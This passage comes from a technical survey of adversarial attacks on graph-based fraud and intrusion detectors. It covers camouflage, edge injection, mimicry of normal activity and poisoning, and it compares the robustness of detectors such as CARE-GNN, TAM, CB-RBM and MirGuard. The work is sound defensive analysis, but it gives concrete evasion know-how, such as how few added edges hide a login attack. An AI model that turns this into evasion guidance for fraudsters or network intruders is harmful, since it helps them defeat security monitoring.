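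F1 fell by an average of 50 percentage points for GDN and 36 for TopoGDN. The GDN figure is larger than the 39.16% in the paper's abstract.

Most of the resulting errors were probably false alarms. If the target is anomalous no more often than its dataset as a whole, hiding every anomaly on SJVAir would make at most 25% of the decisions wrong. Under BETA, GDN got 70% wrong, so at least 45% of its decisions were false alarms. By the same calculation, false alarms make up more than half of the errors in each of the six tests. A camouflage test would attack only the periods when the target is truly anomalous and report the share of them the detector misses.

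The choice of sensors mattered more than the method of changing their readings. On SWaT, GDN's accuracy fell to 73% when the attacker gave five random sensors random values, and to 61% with a version of Nettack that changes only features. When Nettack's method was applied to the sensors BETA chose, accuracy fell to 44%, close to the 43% under BETA itself. The random attack did the least damage, although it made much larger changes because it could use any value in a sensor's range.

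Altering a few sensors can be enough to fool a detector. On SJVAir, altering one sensor reduced GDN's correct decisions to 50%, altering six reduced them to 25%, and altering every sensor except the target reduced them to 23%. TopoGDN was generally harder to fool by altering only a few sensors.

Other details of the test make its budget hard to interpret. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 from a random start, so a reading that started at one end of its allowed range could get only halfway to the other. A more thorough search might do more damage. On the other hand, 26 of the SWaT nodes are actuators, such as pumps and valves, which mostly have discrete states. A pump that reports 0 for off and 1 for on can't plausibly report 0.1. The printed update formula also sets the readings of all unaltered sensors, including the target's, to zero. This contradicts the attack's stated limits and is probably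 a notation error, but it's worth checking the code before rerunning BETA.

### When changed features also change the edges

BETA leaves the sensor graph unchanged. Other detectors build the graph from the features they receive, so changing a feature can add or remove edges. One of the random-walk detectors that Lai and colleagues attacked does this. On KDD-99, it connects two records if their similarity exceeds 0.8.

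Suppose each record has two features, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. A target at (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.6 to normal records at (3, 1), which is too low for an edge. The attacker changes another record from (3, 1) to (2, 2). Its similarity to both the target and the normal records is 0.89, so it gains an edge to the target and keeps its edges to the normal records. The walker can now reach the target through this record, although the target hasn't changed.

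Lai and colleagues kept the targets' features fixed because a malicious connection needs them to do its work. To choose which other records to change, they first ran their edge attack as if they could edit the graph directly. The non-target records at the ends of the edited edges became the ones to change. They then tried two objectives. One lowered the targets' anomaly scores directly. The other made the similarities match the edited graph by minimising

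$$\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j) - \hat w_{ij}\right|$$

where the sum covers the edited pairs and $\hat w_{ij}$ is the edge weight that the edge attack wanted. At the end, the attack rounds discrete features, which can push a similarity back across the threshold.

The second objective hid more targets in most tests. One likely reason is that an edge appears only when the similarity between two records passes the threshold. A pair just below the threshold has no effect on the anomaly score, so the first objective doesn't reward bringing the two records closer.

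The budget was generous because it limited how many records the attacker could change but not how far each record's features could move within their possible values. The limit came from the number of records involved in the edge attack, which on KDD-99 was 1% to 6% of about 10,100, or roughly 5 to 30 for each of the 20 targets. Lai and colleagues judged stealth by how many edges changed, which doesn't show whether the altered records would themselves raise alarms.

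They also passed the altered KDD-99 data to three detectors that don't use graphs. With the largest budget, the second objective lowered the targets' average anomaly scores by 47% for an isolation forest, 34% for Beta-VAE (which compresses and rebuilds each record), and 6% for ECOD (which looks for extreme values). The targets' own features were unchanged, so their scores can only have fallen because the altered records shifted what these detectors learned as normal. This poisoning attack would therefore not affect a detector that isn't trained on the altered records. Using the edge attack to choose which records to change didn't help by itself. With the first objective, it lowered the scores less than changing randomly chosen records did.

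### Which features an attacker can set

Attackers can't change every feature. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the example of a bank, where a fraudster can fake transactions but can't easily change a customer's age. The paper therefore attacks edges and only outlines how PGD could change features.

Features that look easy to change may be tied to the graph. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack that alters an account's numbers of followers, friends, posts and active days while leaving the graph unchanged. If the graph contains every follower, comparing the follower count with the account's edges would expose an increase made without new edges. The number of active days also can't increase faster than time passes.

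*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) builds such rules into the search. Its method, CAPX, penalises changes that break the rules and can learn them from data when nobody has written them down. The researchers tested it on loan applications, network traffic, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems. Learned rules need checking, though, because they describe past records, and a fraudster may be able to do something new.

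In payment networks, the launderer chooses some of the most informative features. Heijmans and colleagues list splitting large transfers and timing payments to stay below reporting thresholds among known evasion tactics. But they leave testing changes to amounts and times for future work, so the fall in PR-AUC they measured may understate the risk.

Few changes remain feasible under their restrictions on which payments an attacker can redirect and to which accounts. In one of their test sets, an attacker who could send any payment to any account would have about 440 billion single changes to choose from. A launderer who can redirect only illicit payments, and only to criminal accounts, has about 10 million. Unrestricted attacks on 10% of all payments lowered PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Comparing them with the restricted attacks isn't fair, because in the same test set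 they had a budget of about 86,000 payments, while the largest restricted budget was about 800.

On the review site, some features have so few allowed combinations of values that the tester can list them all. The fake account has one review, which gives the kettle five stars and has to stay online. If the attacker can add up to five reviews of one to five stars each, only 66 combinations of review count and average rating are possible. Lowering the average to 4.0 takes at least one more review, such as one with three stars. PGD with separate limits on the two features could lower the average without adding a review, which a real account can't do. For any given choice of products to review, the tester can score all 66 combinations without using gradients.

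## Choosing a detector that checks a node against its neighbours

A fraudster can set many features of an account they own, but not the features of the honest accounts around it. Several detectors exploit this by comparing a node with its neighbours. The comparisons differ, so what an attacker must forge to avoid detection depends on the detector.

| Design | What an attacker has to forge |
|---|---|
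| Filter out unlike neighbours | Own features that make honest neighbours look similar |
| Group neighbours by known label | A neighbourhood with few known frauds |
| Score similarity to neighbours | Features that match the neighbours' features |
| Robust aggregation | A majority of ordinary neighbours |
| Measure variation among neighbours | An ordinary amount of difference from them |
| Test whether features and context fit | Neighbours whose average suits the node's features |

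### Filtering out unlike neighbours

CARE-GNN, Dou and colleagues' detector, aggregates only the neighbours that most resemble a node. A small network predicts from each node's own features whether it is fraudulent, and the similarity of two nodes is 1 minus the difference between the predictions for them. The network is trained on fraud labels, so it can give more weight to the features that separate frauds from honest nodes. For each type of edge, CARE-GNN ranks a node's neighbours by similarity and keeps the top fraction $p$.

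The algorithm also learns $p$ during training. After each pass over the training data, it raises or lowers $p$ by a fixed step and counts the step as a success if the average distance between nodes and their neighbours did not rise. This rewards similar neighbours, which isn't quite the same as rewarding correct fraud detection.

In the earlier example, the target and its four accomplices were at distance 3, and ten honest neighbours at the centre were enough to defeat plain averaging. A filter that keeps the half of the neighbours most similar to the target would keep all four accomplices and discard many of the honest neighbours, so the attacker would need 24 honest neighbours instead of ten.

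But the filter helps the attacker if the target's own features already look normal. Suppose the target's feature is at the centre and only its accomplices are at 3. The attacker still needs seven honest neighbours to defeat plain averaging. With the filter, two are enough, because it keeps both of them and only one accomplice, and the average falls to 0.75.

Xie and colleagues object to similarity filters because a fraudster's features can be the same as an honest user's. Their detector, CRoC, trains on simulated camouflage. In every training round, it shuffles the features among all nodes and mixes them with the originals, but leaves the edges unchanged. Most fraudulent nodes then have an honest node's features mixed into their own, so the GNN has to learn to recognise them by their edges. With few labels, CRoC raised AUROC by up to 14% over ordinary GNNs on real datasets. To evade such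 a detector, an attacker has to fake the pattern of interactions as well as a profile.

PC-GNN (2021) also selects neighbours with a learned distance, but it was designed mainly to handle the shortage of frauds. It samples the training nodes so that the rare class appears more often. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) found far fewer frauds than honest nodes among the labelled neighbours of training nodes in Yelp, Amazon and a financial network, so a filter that looks for fraudulent neighbours often has very few to keep.

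Published scores for PC-GNN vary widely even without an attack. *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.81 on YelpChi, with each type of edge given to PC-GNN separately. *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.60, on a graph with about as many edges as all three types merged. Merging may explain much of the gap, because the filter can no longer treat same-user edges differently from same-month edges. An evaluator should test a filtering detector on the edges it will receive in use.

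### Grouping neighbours by label

GAGA, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs*, keeps all of a node's neighbours but averages the known honest, known fraudulent and unlabelled ones separately. It computes these averages for each type of edge and each number of steps from the node. With three types of edges and two steps, GAGA describes a node by 21 vectors, including a copy of the node's own features for each type of edge. A transformer then learns how much weight to give each vector. GAGA hides the node's own label so that the detector can't simply copy it.

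Dilution doesn't work well against this design. If the target's four accomplices are known frauds, their average stays at 3 however many honest neighbours the attacker adds. The attacker has to cut the links to the accomplices or make the other groups look so normal that the transformer gives the fraudulent group little weight.

The protection depends on the labels. Accomplices who haven't been caught belong to the unlabelled group, where ten unlabelled honest accounts dilute the average just as they would in an ordinary GNN. Wang and colleagues note that their method reduces to normal aggregation when a node has hardly any labelled neighbours. New accounts also start without labels, which helps explain why GAGA held up better than the filtering detectors in most of the injection tests by Choi and colleagues.

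### Removing unlike edges

Without labels, a detector can still check whether connected nodes resemble each other. *Truncated Affinity Maximization* (Qiao and Pang, 2023) observes that normal nodes tend to resemble their neighbours more than anomalies do. Its detector, TAM, trains a GNN to make neighbours' embeddings similar, then gives a high anomaly score to nodes whose embeddings still differ from their neighbours'.

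Message passing works against this by averaging the differences away. TAM therefore removes suspiciously long edges before the GNN aggregates. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the features of nodes $i$ and $j$, $\bar d$ the average over all edges, and $m_i$ the length of node $i$'s longest edge, the probability of removing an edge longer than $\bar d$ is

$$\frac{d_{ij}-\bar d}{m_i-\bar d}\cdot\frac{d_{ij}-\bar d}{m_j-\bar d}$$

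Suppose the average length is 1 and an edge of length 3 joins a fraudulent account to an honest one. If this is the fraudulent account's longest edge and the honest account's longest is 5, the probability that TAM removes the edge is $1 \times \frac{1}{2}$, or one half. TAM repeats the removal several times, trains a GNN on each resulting graph, and averages the scores. It never removes an edge shorter than the average in that round, so an attacker can keep a connection by copying enough of the neighbour's features to bring the edge below that average.

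Detection performance depends heavily on how edges are removed. On Amazon, AUROC was 0.48 with all edges kept, 0.59 after removing the least similar 5%, and 0.71 with TAM's rule.

On YelpChi, TAM scored only 0.56, though the best of the seven detectors it was compared with scored 0.50. Merging all types of edges raised TAM's score only to 0.58. On the same-user edges, fraud rings are a likely cause of the low score, because frauds there mostly connect to each other. For example, three fake accounts with identical profiles that connect only to each other are perfectly similar to their neighbours, so this kind of score rates them as normal. On the merged graph, a fraudulent review's neighbours are barely more likely to be fraudulent than reviews in general, so there is little for a similarity score to detect.

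Qiao and Pang also tested TAM against feature camouflage by replacing some of the anomalies' attributes with the normal average. With 30% replaced, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on Amazon and from 0.56 to 0.53 on YelpChi. This is a mild test, because the anomalies kept 70% of their attributes and the replacements were not chosen to lower the score. TAM also can't directly score a node without neighbours, and most fraudulent reviews on YelpChi have no neighbours when only same-user edges are used.

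### Robust aggregation

A robust aggregator such as the median or the Soft Medoid is most useful against extreme accounts that an attacker injects. In the running example, one new account 9 units beyond the centre brought the average down to the alarm radius, but the median of the same six vectors is still 3.

Robust aggregation still fails when most of an anomalous node's neighbours are ordinary, so it suits a site where honest connections are hard to get. On a review site, an attacker can gain that majority with almost no effort by reviewing a single popular product.

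### Nodes that are unusually smooth

The average also hides how much the neighbours differ from the node. Spectral detectors measure this variation by treating a feature as a signal over the graph. The signal has low frequency if connected nodes have similar values and high frequency if their values differ sharply. Earlier spectral detectors, such as BWGNN (2022), look for anomalies in the high frequencies. Liu and colleagues argue that camouflaged nodes can instead make the signal unusually smooth. For example, if paid reviewers all give five stars, their ratings vary less than those of honest customers.

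Their detector, EGNN, computes the variation around each node. For a feature $x$ and a node $i$ with degree $d_i$, it is

$$E_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in N(i)}\left(\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2}{\frac{x_i^2}{d_i}+\sum_{j \in N(i)}\frac{x_j^2}{d_j}}$$

Measuring variation distinguishes two accounts from an earlier example that had the same average. Both had a newness of 0.3, but the honest account's neighbours ranged from 0.2 to 0.4, while the fake account had three neighbours at 0.1 and one at 0.9. If all the accounts have the same degree, the variation is 0.04 for the honest account and 0.52 for the fake one.

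In the kettle example, the three fake accounts connect only to each other and all have newness 0.9, so their variation is 0. A detector that looks only for high variation would miss them. After one of them reviews the charger, its variation rises to 0.57. To evade a detector that flags both unusually low and unusually high variation, the attacker has to give the account neighbours that differ from it about as much as an honest customer's neighbours differ from that customer.

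In the real-world Amazon dataset, frauds have lower variation than normal nodes in 12 of 25 features. For YelpChi, the paper reports lower variation in 26 of 32 features in one place and in half of them in another. Low variation is therefore common among frauds, but it isn't enough to identify them by itself.

EGNN combines $E_i$ with a low-variation signal, $2-E_i$, using a small network that sets the mixture for each node and feature. On YelpChi, AUROC was 0.836 with the first signal alone, 0.835 with the second alone, and 0.881 with the learned mixture. Each signal can be calculated from the other, so the second adds no new information, and the gain must come from the mixing network, which also receives the node's original features. Liu and colleagues instead take the gain as evidence that both signals are needed. An equal mixture is always 1, which erases the variation and fits its AUROC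 of 0.50 on YelpChi. On Amazon, the equal mixture still reached 0.86, so something other than variation must have helped there.

EGNN needs labels, and these tests used 40% of the nodes for training. Liu and colleagues also assume that all edges are reliable and did not test EGNN against an attack, so its resistance to added edges is unknown.

### How CB-RBM compares features with context

Bayram and Cordy designed CB-RBM (October 2026) to work without fraud labels. It tests whether a node's features fit its neighbourhood context. This context is the average of the neighbours' features, except that the detector flips the sign of any feature on which nodes tend to have the opposite value to their neighbours, so that agreement always counts as positive.

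The model is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network whose hidden units each respond to some pattern in the input. Training on nodes presumed legitimate teaches it to assign them a low "free energy", a measure of how poorly an input fits. The Context Boost score is the amount by which the free energy falls when the model sees the context as well as the features:

$$\mathrm{CB} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\mathrm{softplus}(a_j+g_j)-\mathrm{softplus}(a_j)\right]$$

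Here $\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$, $a_j$ is the response of hidden unit $j$ to the node's own features, and $g_j$ is its response to the context. A learned gate shrinks $g_j$ when the context doesn't resemble the contexts in the training data. The table shows what one unit contributes.

| Response to own features | Response to context | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.88 |
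| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| −4 | 3 | 0.30 |

A unit adds a large amount to the score only when the features and the context both activate it. The detector flags nodes with a low total score. On the Ethereum graph, a typical legitimate wallet scored 1,046 and an injected one 28.

In practice, the context matters far more than the features. Bayram and Cordy swapped each separately and found that legitimate features with random context raised alarms as reliably as fraudulent features did. On Ethereum, the detector missed most nodes with fraudulent features and legitimate context, but it still caught many of them on Reddit, where the features are more informative.

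### What the separation theorem proves

Bayram and Cordy prove that legitimate nodes score higher on average than attackers under five assumptions:

1. Legitimate nodes' features agree with their context on average.
2. After training, some hidden units respond positively to both features and context with at least a certain probability.
3. Features and contexts have a limited average size.
4. An attacker's context activates each hidden unit only weakly on average.
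5. For legitimate nodes, the gains from the units in the second assumption exceed the losses from all units by a margin $\gamma$ per unit.

By the fifth assumption, legitimate nodes score at least $n\gamma$ on average, where $n$ is the number of hidden units. Softplus never rises by more than its input does, so unit $j$ contributes at most $g_j$ to an attacker's score if the context activates it, and at most zero otherwise, whatever features the attacker chooses. If the fourth assumption limits this contribution to $\gamma-\varepsilon$ per unit on average, the two groups' average scores differ by at least $n\varepsilon$.

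A gap between average scores doesn't by itself limit the number of errors, because individual scores vary. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the share of legitimate nodes flagged is at most four times the variance of their scores divided by the squared gap. If the gap were 1,000 and the standard deviation 100, at most 4% would be flagged. However, the upper limit on variance that the assumptions guarantee is 8,300 times the measured variance on Ethereum and 237,000 times on Reddit, so the theorem can fail to limit the error rate in practice.

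The fourth assumption also excludes the most dangerous attacker, one who has obtained a convincing context. The theorem explains why a node without such a context should score low, but not how many edges an attacker needs to get one.

### Results on four attacks

The researchers tested four ways of adding a fraudulent node:

- **Isolated injection:** the node has fraudulent features and a random context.
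- **Feature camouflage:** the node has legitimate features and a random context.
- **Fake clique:** the node has fraudulent features and links to 50 decoys, which are slightly altered copies of legitimate nodes and all link to each other.
- **Links to hubs:** the node has fraudulent features and links to the ten legitimate nodes with the most connections.

The table gives AUROC for three of the attacks. The features-only model is the same kind of Boltzmann machine without the context.

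| Attack | Graph | CB-RBM | Features only | DOMINANT | CoLA | OCGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated injection | Ethereum | 0.999 | 0.868 | 0.969 | 0.564 | 0.773 |
| Isolated injection | Reddit | 0.994 | 0.600 | 0.980 | 0.937 | 0.945 |
| Feature camouflage | Ethereum | 0.999 | 0.513 | 0.964 | 0.573 | 0.689 |
| Feature camouflage | Reddit | 0.996 | 0.524 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.963 |
| Links to hubs | Ethereum | 0.976 | 0.868 | 0.970 | 0.721 | 0.619 |
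| Links to hubs | Reddit | 0.973 | 0.600 | 0.932 | 0.779 | 0.783 |

CB-RBM scored above 0.99 against the fake clique on both the Ethereum and Reddit graphs. OCGNN, which encloses normal embeddings in a sphere, scored 0.56 on Ethereum and 0.68 on Reddit. At a 5% false positive rate, OCGNN caught 0.5% of the attackers linked to hubs on Ethereum and none of those in cliques on Reddit.

The features-only model could not detect attackers under feature camouflage, because their features came from legitimate nodes. Its AUROC of 0.51 confirms that CB-RBM relies on context to detect them. But the random contexts in the first two attacks are also easy to spot because they don't come from real neighbours, and an attacker trying to avoid detection would choose something better. On Reddit, the cosine similarity between features and signed context, which needs no training, detected both attacks perfectly.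 Its AUROC fell to 0.89 when attackers linked to hubs, so that attack is a better basis for comparing detectors.

Labels can make up for a simpler design. The decision-tree detector XGBGraph, trained on 932 known phishing wallets, scored 0.997 against links to hubs on Ethereum, higher than CB-RBM. With only 166 known offenders on Reddit, it scored 0.64.

CB-RBM's clearer advantage is that its threshold stays usable as legitimate behaviour changes. Bayram and Cordy let the features drift for 20 steps with every threshold fixed. On Ethereum, DOMINANT then flagged 99% of legitimate wallets, compared with 5.2% for CB-RBM and 7.0% for OCGNN. Changes to the edges did more harm. With 10% more edges, CB-RBM flagged about 13% of legitimate nodes on both graphs until the researchers reset the threshold on current data.

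### How much legitimate context defeats it

To find the point where CB-RBM fails, Bayram and Cordy gradually replaced the context of Ethereum attackers with the average context of legitimate wallets. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 66% of attackers with their own context, 56% when half the context was legitimate, and 4% when all of it was. Detection fell below 50% when about 56% of the context was legitimate. If a wallet has four fraudulent neighbours, six honest ones with average features would be enough to pass this point.

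This attack is much stronger than linking to hubs. On Ethereum, CB-RBM caught 97% of the attackers that linked to hubs. Hubs are unusual accounts, so the average of ten of them probably doesn't look like an ordinary neighbourhood. An evaluator should also let the attacker link to ordinary accounts, preferably ones chosen to suit the target's features.

On Reddit, the same experiment gave the opposite result. CB-RBM caught every attacker with the average legitimate context but only 11% of those with the context that banned users already had. Detection fell below 50% when about 58% of the context was the attackers' own. By the paper's measure, banned users agreed with their neighbours slightly more than legitimate users did (0.71 compared with 0.68), so they did not need to borrow other users' neighbours. This is consistent with the detector's near-chance result on Reddit's real offenders.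 In the limit, an attacker whose genuine connections suit their features is indistinguishable from a legitimate user.

### Attackers who know the model

The white-box attack described earlier left CB-RBM far worse than chance on Reddit but better than chance on Ethereum. Bayram and Cordy suggest that Reddit is more vulnerable because it has 73 features to change, compared with Ethereum's 38, and because the model has learned a pattern of close agreement there, so small coordinated changes move the score further.

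None of the alternatives to averaging the neighbours' features helped. The researchers scored each method by multiplying the share of attackers it caught by the share of legitimate nodes it did not flag after drift. Under the white-box attack on Ethereum, the score was 0.33 with the mean, 0.26 with learned attention weights, 0.22 with weights based on degree, and 0.15 with the maximum. The researchers did not test a median, so a robust aggregator might still do better.

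Results also depend on model size. On Reddit, increasing the number of hidden units from 128 to 256 or more reduced the combined score against links to hubs from 0.81 to as little as 0.33. An operator with no known frauds to test on would have to construct attacks to notice this drop.

### Fraud in the training data

CB-RBM needs no fraud labels, but it needs a set of nodes that are mostly legitimate. The next table shows its results when the researchers mixed frauds into the data used for training and for setting the threshold. All values are percentages.

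| Frauds in the data | False alarms, Ethereum | Hub-linked attackers caught, Ethereum | Hub-linked attackers caught, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 80.5 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 39.0 | 66.0 |

On Ethereum, the falling false alarm rate is a warning sign. As with OCGNN's sphere, frauds use up part of the alarm allowance, which is 5% here, and this makes the threshold more lenient. AUROC stayed at 0.99 throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

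Even in the clean rows, detection rates are well below those in the main results, where CB-RBM caught 96.8% of these attackers on Ethereum and 88.2% on Reddit. For this test, the researchers refitted the model on a somewhat smaller share of the legitimate nodes. The detection rate at a fixed threshold is therefore likely to vary more than an operator would expect from the AUROC.

### Why YelpChi is difficult

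On YelpChi's same-month edges, fraudulent reviews again match their context slightly better than honest ones do. CB-RBM's AUROC was 0.77 for isolated injection, 0.79 for feature camouflage and 0.75 for the fake clique, while GraphSAGE, trained on fraud labels, scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99. CB-RBM scored higher only against links to hubs, at 0.98 to GraphSAGE's 0.97. An operator with plenty of reliable labels has little reason to prefer CB-RBM on such a graph.

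Bayram and Cordy suggest using CB-RBM as a second stage that cancels another detector's alarms when a node's features fit its context. On YelpChi, this removed 88% to 94% of the false alarms caused by drift. But the filter also cancels correct alarms. CB-RBM by itself caught only 34.5% of isolated injections and 15% of clique attackers on YelpChi, so a system that keeps only the alarms CB-RBM confirms can't exceed those rates. Before adding the filter, an operator should measure how many real frauds it would let through.

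## What happens in intrusion detection

An intruder in a computer network can surround suspicious events with ordinary ones but can rarely remove the suspicious ones from the graph, because the machines log each action as it happens. A fraudster, by contrast, can often delete an old post or close an account.

### Provenance graphs and login graphs

A provenance graph shows what happens inside one computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Its edges are events from the operating system's log, such as a process reading a file, starting another process or sending data to an address. Each edge has a direction, a type and a time.

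Attacks make up a tiny part of these graphs. Most tests use logs from exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a team of hackers attacked computers while they were in normal use. In CADETS-E3, a dataset from 2018, 68 of the roughly 281,600 nodes in the test data belong to the attacks.

A login graph covers a whole network. Its nodes are machines, and an edge means that one machine logged in to or contacted another. An intruder who controls one machine usually tries to reach others, which creates edges between machines that normally have no contact. Detectors for these graphs often score edges, so the attacker needs to hide a particular login or contact rather than a node.

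### A budget for additions only

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) assumes that the log is append-only or reveals any tampering. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An et al., 2026) likewise assumes that the operating system's kernel and logging software are trustworthy. This assumption fails if the intruder takes over the kernel. Logging software can also lose events without any interference from an intruder.

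Under this assumption, the edge budget counts only additions. If $A_{ij}$ is the number of events from node $i$ to node $j$, and $P$ is the set of pairs between which the intruder can cause events, the allowed graphs are

$$\mathcal{B}^{+}_{\Delta}(A) = \Big\{A' : A'_{ij} \ge A_{ij},\ \ \sum_{i,j}(A'_{ij}-A_{ij}) \le \Delta,\ \ A'_{ij}=A_{ij} \text{ if } (i,j) \notin P\Big\}$$

The set $P$ is smaller than in most tests on social networks. Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *MirGuard* that a file can't send data to the network by itself and that two network connections can't act on each other. Every event needs a process at one end, usually one that the intruder controls.

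Being unable to delete edges weakens the attacker only slightly. In the tests on citation networks described earlier, adding one edge changed far more predictions than deleting one.

The budget also leaves out attacks in which the intruder replaces a rare action with a series of common ones that has the same result, instead of adding events around it. The rare action never happens, so its edge never exists and the new graph lies outside $\mathcal{B}^{+}_{\Delta}(A)$, even though nobody erased anything from the log. *MARLIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats replacement and added activity as separate kinds of evasion.

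### The 2023 mimicry study

Mimicry attacks, which make an intrusion resemble normal activity, predate GNN detectors by about twenty years. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) showed that they still work against detectors based on provenance graphs, and attributed this to design choices that many of these detectors share. Broadly, their attack adds ordinary activity around the malicious part of the graph until the whole graph looks like normal use.

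Yan and colleagues list StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector as highly vulnerable to camouflage, but none of the three uses a GNN. StreamSpot and Unicorn condense a whole graph into a short summary and compare it with summaries of normal activity, while ProvDetector looks for rare chains of events.

Detectors that score single nodes or edges appear to hold up better. Li and colleagues mark FLASH, a GNN that scores nodes, as resistant to this attack but not to replaced actions. In a later benchmark, which Yang and colleagues summarise, the attack barely affected detectors of this type. The results conflict for NodLink, which Li and colleagues mark as vulnerable but which was largely unaffected in the benchmark.

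### Why a single node is harder to dilute

Suppose a detector summarises a graph by the share of its events that are unusual and raises an alarm above 1%. An intrusion produces 20 of the 1,000 events in a graph, all of them unusual, so the share is 2%. Adding 1,000 ordinary events anywhere on the computer lowers the share to 1%, and the detector no longer raises an alarm.

A GNN that scores single nodes uses only each node's surroundings, often within two steps. Ordinary events elsewhere on the computer don't change those scores, so an intruder whose attack involves ten processes has to disguise each one separately. One failure may expose the rest, because an analyst can follow the edges from a flagged process. If each disguise worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would work only about 35% of the time.

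The effect of camouflage also depends on how a detector combines the anomaly scores of a node's edges. As with neighbours' features, adding ordinary edges dilutes an average but can't lower a maximum. If a process's most suspicious event scores 2, the maximum stays at 2 however many low-scoring events the intruder adds.

The maximum isn't completely safe, though. A GNN usually calculates an edge's score from the embeddings of the two nodes it joins, and added neighbours change those embeddings. An attacker who chooses the additions well may lower the score of the suspicious event itself.

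### Hiding a login with two edges

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested a camouflage attack on VGRNN, EULER and ARGUS. These detectors split a log of events between machines into time windows. They merge all events between two machines in the same window into one edge, so repeating a login in that window adds no new edge. A GNN computes an embedding for each machine in each window, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, carries information from one window to the next. The detector then flags edges that seem unlikely given the embeddings.

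The attacker knew the trained detector, which stayed fixed, and used gradients to choose which edges to add, from 2 to 50 in total. The attack succeeded only if the detector flagged neither the target event nor the events added to cover it.

The researchers used three sets of logs. LANL covers 17,649 machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and OpTC covers 814 machines in a DARPA exercise. The third came from a large company's network, to which the researchers added simulated attacks. The table shows the percentage of attack events that escaped detection.

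| Data | Detector | No added edges | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL | VGRNN | 12 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LANL | EULER | 13 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LANL | ARGUS | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| OpTC | VGRNN | 0 | 0 | 24 | 28 | 88 |
| OpTC | EULER | 3 | 38 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| OpTC | ARGUS | 2 | 20 | 50 | 98 | 100 |
| Company | VGRNN | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Company | EULER | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
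| Company | ARGUS | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 21 |

On LANL, two edges hid all attack events from EULER and ARGUS, but VGRNN needed five. The paper's text gives the two-edge result without this exception. On OpTC, ten edges hid nearly all attack events from EULER and ARGUS, while VGRNN still caught most of them. All three detectors score single edges, so that design doesn't protect a detector from an attacker who optimises against it.

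### How a poor detector can look robust

On the company's data, the detectors withstood even 50 added edges, but they were of little use before the attack because only about 1% to 5% of their alarms were correct. In one test, ARGUS found 528 attack events and raised 1.5 million false alarms, or 2,896 per event.

Wang and colleagues found that the edges that would have hidden the target best were suspicious enough to raise an alarm, while edges that passed as normal couldn't hide it. A detector that flags nearly everything unusual leaves the attacker few inconspicuous edges to add. But a detector that flags every event is useless, even though it can't be evaded, because it doesn't distinguish attacks from normal activity.

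The detailed results fit this explanation. On the company's data, at least 94% of the covering events passed as normal, so the search had apparently selected edges that avoided detection but did little to hide the attack. The attack backfired against EULER, which missed the same 3% of attack events as before but now also flagged some of the events added as cover.

A fair comparison of two detectors' robustness requires thresholds that give both the same false positive rate. The study leaves out two detectors, PIKACHU and Anomal-E, partly because the attack needs gradients that they don't provide. They may still be vulnerable, since an attacker could search for a successful attack using only their scores.

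### MirGuard: training for stability

MirGuard trains its GNN to give similar embeddings to a graph and to altered copies of it. In each copy, the training procedure adds or removes edges and nodes, or swaps features between nodes of the same type. It never adds an impossible edge, such as one from a file directly to the network. For two altered copies $i$ and $j$ of the same graph, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_i, p_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_i, p_k)/\tau)}$$

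where $p_i$ is a vector that the network computes for copy $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the graphs used for comparison, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is low when two copies of one graph resemble each other more than they resemble unrelated graphs.

MirGuard detects anomalies by grouping the embeddings of normal training data into clusters. A new embedding's score is its distance to the nearest cluster centre, divided by the average such distance in training. The score therefore has the weaknesses of other distance-based detectors, but MirGuard's training can reduce how far each added edge moves the embedding.

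Sang and colleagues added edges between malicious and normal nodes and compared MirGuard with three other GNN detectors under this attack. The table below gives F1 scores at different attack rates. The last column is calculated from the paper's F1 and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

| Detector | No attack | 20% | 50% | Malicious nodes missed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 0.949 | 0.749 | 0.489 | 5% |
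| MAGIC | 0.970 | 0.800 | 0.533 | Figures inconsistent |
| FLASH | 0.972 | 0.759 | 0.657 | 20% |
| MirGuard | 0.989 | 0.932 | 0.887 | 9% |

MirGuard's F1 score fell least, but F1 overstates its advantage against camouflage because the score also counts false alarms. At the 20% rate, ThreaTrace missed fewer malicious nodes than MirGuard, and ThreaTrace's F1 fell mainly because its precision dropped from 0.90 to 0.62. At the 50% rate, MirGuard missed about 9% of malicious nodes and FLASH missed about 26%.

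Some of the published figures can't be right. MAGIC's precision at the 50% rate is 0.334, so its F1 could be at most 0.50 even if it found every malicious node, but the paper reports 0.533. ThreaTrace's figures at 50% have the same problem.

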